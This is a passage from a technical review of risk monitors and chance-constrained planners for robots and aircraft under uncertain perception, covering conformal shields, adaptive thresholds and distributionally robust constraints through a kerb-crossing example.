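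If the true model is in the set, the monitor provably never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that knows the true model but sees only the readings. This is because the monitor reports the highest risk given by any model in the set. However, even the ideal monitor can report a low risk when a vehicle is coming.

Computing the maximum is harder, because the worst model depends on the readings. After "clear", the worst sensor at the kerb is one that misses 40% of vehicles, and the risk of a vehicle is 4.7%. After "blocked", the worst is one that misses only 20%, because its "blocked" is better evidence of a vehicle, and the risk is 47.1%. No single sensor gives both figures. If the true miss rate is 20%, the monitor's figures after one reading average 11.9%, although vehicles come only 10% of the time, so the monitor is miscalibrated by design. Skurka and colleagues show how to find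 the maximum in time polynomial in the length of the record.

The method learns the probability ranges from recorded runs of the system and collects more data where the monitor's verdict is still uncertain. With equal amounts of data, its monitors were safer and more accurate than monitors that learned to raise alarms directly from the readings. However, the designer has to list the states and possible transitions beforehand, and no model in the set includes a hazard the designer leaves out. A range learned from a finite sample can also exclude the true probability.

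In the kerb example, the repeated reading is a fault of this kind, because the range of 20% to 40% applies to each reading regardless of earlier ones. The robot computes a worst-case risk of 0.97% after three readings, but its true risk is still 2.4%. The lemma remains true, but it doesn't apply to this robot because the real sensor is outside the set.

Enlarging the set to include repeated readings would stop the robot from ever crossing, because a second "clear" might add no evidence. The designer would have to give the robot a new source of evidence, perhaps a sensor in another position that can see past the parked van.

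Two errors together can also take the robot outside a set that contains each one separately. Suppose the designer allows for miss rates up to 40% but fixes the vehicle rate at 10%. If the sensor misses 40% of vehicles and vehicles come in 20% of episodes, the risk after three "clear" readings is 2.1%. Either error alone would have left the risk under 1%.

### Calibrating on past errors

Conformal prediction, which sets its error margin from past errors, doesn't require the designer to choose a set of models.

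Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply conformal prediction to a plane that taxis using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They start with a shield, which permits an action only if the plane could still keep its risk below a limit λ afterwards. This shield needs the plane's true position, which the network can only estimate. Conformal prediction turns that estimate into a set of possible positions, and the new shield permits only actions that the original would permit at every position in the set. They report that the plane was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with one that treated the network's estimate as the true position.

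The set contains the true position with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the designer accepts. The paper's abstract presents this as a guarantee for each observation, but the formula only guarantees an average over all images and positions. A robot can meet that average and still fail in the situations where failure is dangerous.

In the kerb example, suppose the robot predicts either "empty" or "vehicle or empty" and crosses only if the prediction is "empty". The table gives the share of cases in which the prediction includes the truth, assuming the sensor behaves as modelled.

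| Robot predicts "empty" | All episodes | Episodes with a vehicle | Episodes in which the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| After one "clear" reading | 98% | 80% | 97.6% |
| After two | 99.6% | 96% | 99.45% |
| After three | 99.92% | 99.2% | 99.88% |

A robot that always rules out a vehicle could meet a 90% coverage target, because it would be right on every empty road. The two-reading rule meets a 99% target over all episodes, even though it leaves out 4% of the vehicles.

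Calibrating separately on episodes with a vehicle would fix this example, and a 99% target would then require three "clear" readings. But this works only for groups the designer has thought of, and a 99% target requires at least 99 cases from each group. Few designers will have that many recorded cases of a narrow group, such as cyclists at dusk behind a parked van.

Calibration also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and the agent's own policy is part of that source. Under the robot's original policy, the road is empty in 99.45% of episodes whose last two readings are both "clear". If the robot instead keeps looking after a "blocked" reading until it gets two "clear" readings in a row, every episode eventually ends with "clear, clear", so the road is empty in only 90% of them. The sensor, the road and the prediction are unchanged, but the new policy changes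 which episodes end in a crossing, so the calibration data no longer represent them.

Installing the shield changes the policy, so calibration data collected beforehand will not generally have the distribution that the shielded plane produces. Scarbro and colleagues say that the guarantee they want for a single action would follow easily if the data did have that distribution. Even then, the guarantee would be only that a safe continuation probably exists if perception is perfect from that point on. The shield can also leave the plane with no permitted action, in which case they suggest handing over to manual control.

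Cao and Bansal's filter for world models responds to such changes by enlarging its margin after prediction errors. ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues from 2024, also has a margin that adapts, but it adapts to something else. A neural network learns from simulated episodes to estimate the probability that a run will fail from a given belief, and a tree search uses this estimate to compute a failure probability F for each action. The planner picks the most rewarding action whose F is below a threshold, and it adjusts the threshold Δ during the search:

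Δ rises by η(1 − Δ₀) if F > Δ, and falls by ηΔ₀ otherwise

Here Δ₀ is the designer's limit and η sets the speed of adjustment. Moss and colleagues adapted the rule from a conformal method that responds to how often the truth falls outside a prediction. Their version counts an estimate above the threshold as an "error" and does not use real failures.

The threshold settles where a fraction Δ₀ of the risk estimates lie above it. If the designer sets Δ₀ to 1% and every action the search tries has an estimated risk between 20% and 30%, the threshold drifts up towards 30%. The planner never lets the threshold fall below Δ₀, so adaptation can only loosen the limit. Loosening it ensures that the planner always has an action to choose, but the planner then no longer enforces the limit the designer set.

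Even so, adaptation made the planner much safer in two of three simulated tasks. In a task where the agent had to work out its position and stop at the right place, adaptation cut the failure rate from 66% to 1%, which was the limit. In a task about storing carbon dioxide underground, the rate fell from 69% to the 5% limit. The planner probably failed so often without adaptation because its selection formula scores every action above a fixed limit as zero, so when all actions are above it, the planner can't pick out the least dangerous.

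The aircraft results are weaker evidence. The plane could climb, descend or hold its course, and a run failed if the plane was within 50 m of another aircraft's altitude when they met. Moss and colleagues report no failures in 100 runs with adaptation and 3 in 100 without it. If the two versions were equally safe, all three failures would fall on the same version about a quarter of the time. A hundred runs without a failure are also too few to show that the true risk is within the 1% limit.

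The network also learned its failure estimates from the same kind of simulation that tested it. The experiments therefore show that ConstrainedZero can reduce the error from approximate planning. If the real aircraft behaved differently from the simulated one, the search would adjust its threshold to estimates that shared the simulation's errors. Moss and colleagues warn that adapting the limit during approximate planning may lead to deviations from it.

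### Guarding against a range of distributions

A planner can also use its filter's mean and covariance without assuming a particular shape for the belief. Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020), in *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*, use a distributionally robust chance constraint, which requires the collision risk to stay within its limit for every distribution with the mean and covariance that a Kalman filter computes.

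For one straight side of an obstacle, the requirement has a simple form. If σ is the standard deviation of the position error towards the obstacle and the limit is α, the estimated position must be at least this far away:

σ √((1 − α) / α)

With a 1% limit, the distance is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. The larger distance is needed because one distribution with the same average and spread has 1% of its probability exactly 9.95 standard deviations away and the rest very close to the average.

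The robust limit allows for up to 3.8% of the probability lying five standard deviations out on one side, so it protects against the earlier filter, whose estimate is that far off once in a thousand steps.

The guarantee still requires the reported spread to be right. If the filter reports a standard deviation of 10 cm and the true value is 20 cm, a robot with a 1% risk limit keeps 99.5 cm away, which is only about five true standard deviations. The worst-case risk is then 3.9%, so the guarantee fails. The robot would still be extremely safe if the errors were normally distributed, so in practice the method often remains safe with an overconfident filter.

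Worst-case risk has the advantage of always rising with the position uncertainty σ, whereas the usual collision probability can fall when the data get worse. For an obstacle at distance d, the worst-case risk is σ²/(σ² + d²). For two satellites with a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 500 m, it is 4% when σ is 100 m and 81% when σ is 1 km. But to keep it below 1 in 10,000 in this case, a satellite would need to know its relative position to within 4.9 m, or manoeuvre.

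A designer who knows that the distribution is roughly normal can consider a smaller range of distributions. *U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers only those within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a normal one. In its simplest form, this is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The planner assumes that the errors average zero, that their covariance is known and that the chosen distance is large enough to include the true distribution.

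They call these assumptions mild, and point out that the last one always holds if the designer picks a large enough distance. But increasing this distance makes the robot more cautious. Suppose the robot is certain of an obstacle's position and allows for an average error of 1 cm. The worst distribution could move 1% of the probability by 1 m, so with a 1% limit the robot must stay 1 m away. If it allows for 2 cm, it must stay 2 m away.

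### What each method costs

The published comparisons come from different tasks, so comparing the sizes of costs across rows of this table is not very informative.

| Comparison | Failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2025: limit on the average of the worst tenth of the belief, instead of on its best case | 1% instead of 2% | 10% of runs timed out instead of none |
| Han and colleagues, 2026: belief-based filter instead of one that ignores the obstacles' motion, mixed obstacles | 1% instead of 19% | 4.5 s to the goal instead of 3.5 s |
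| The same filters, obstacles approaching head-on | 0% instead of 24% | 4.1 s instead of 2.4 s |
| Moss and colleagues: adaptive instead of fixed threshold, finding a position | 1% instead of 66% | Average reward of 13.1 instead of 27.5 |
| The same planners, carbon storage | 5% instead of 69% | Average reward of 2.6 instead of 6.2 |
| The same planners, aircraft | 0% instead of 3% | None: the reward was also higher |

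In the two tasks where ConstrainedZero lost a lot of reward, the fixed-threshold planner got more reward by breaking its limit in two-thirds of runs, so its reward is not a fair benchmark. The underwater robot's delays are a real drawback, although part of the benefit came simply from predicting the obstacles' motion.

Guarding against every distribution with the same spread is most restrictive in tight spaces. With a position uncertainty of 10 cm and a 1% limit for each wall, a robot 50 cm wide needs a passage about 2.5 m wide, compared with less than 1 m if the error is assumed to follow a normal distribution. Many planners also waste space by drawing a circle around the vehicle, which is 4.8 m across for a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. Wang, Tang and colleagues avoid this waste by using the car's actual outline, but the computation takes longer.

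In the kerb example, the trade-off depends on which fault is present. The table compares waiting for two "clear" readings with waiting for three, over 10,000 episodes.

| What the sensor really does | Crossings, two readings | Crossings, three readings | Collisions, two readings | Collisions, three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 7,330 | 6,569 | 40 | 8 |
| Misses 40% of vehicles | 7,450 | 6,625 | 160 | 64 |
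| Repeats the first reading | 8,300 | 8,300 | 200 | 200 |

The robot gives up about 24 crossings for each collision it avoids if the model is right, and about 9 if the sensor misses 40% of vehicles. When the robot takes repeated readings, the third only adds delay.
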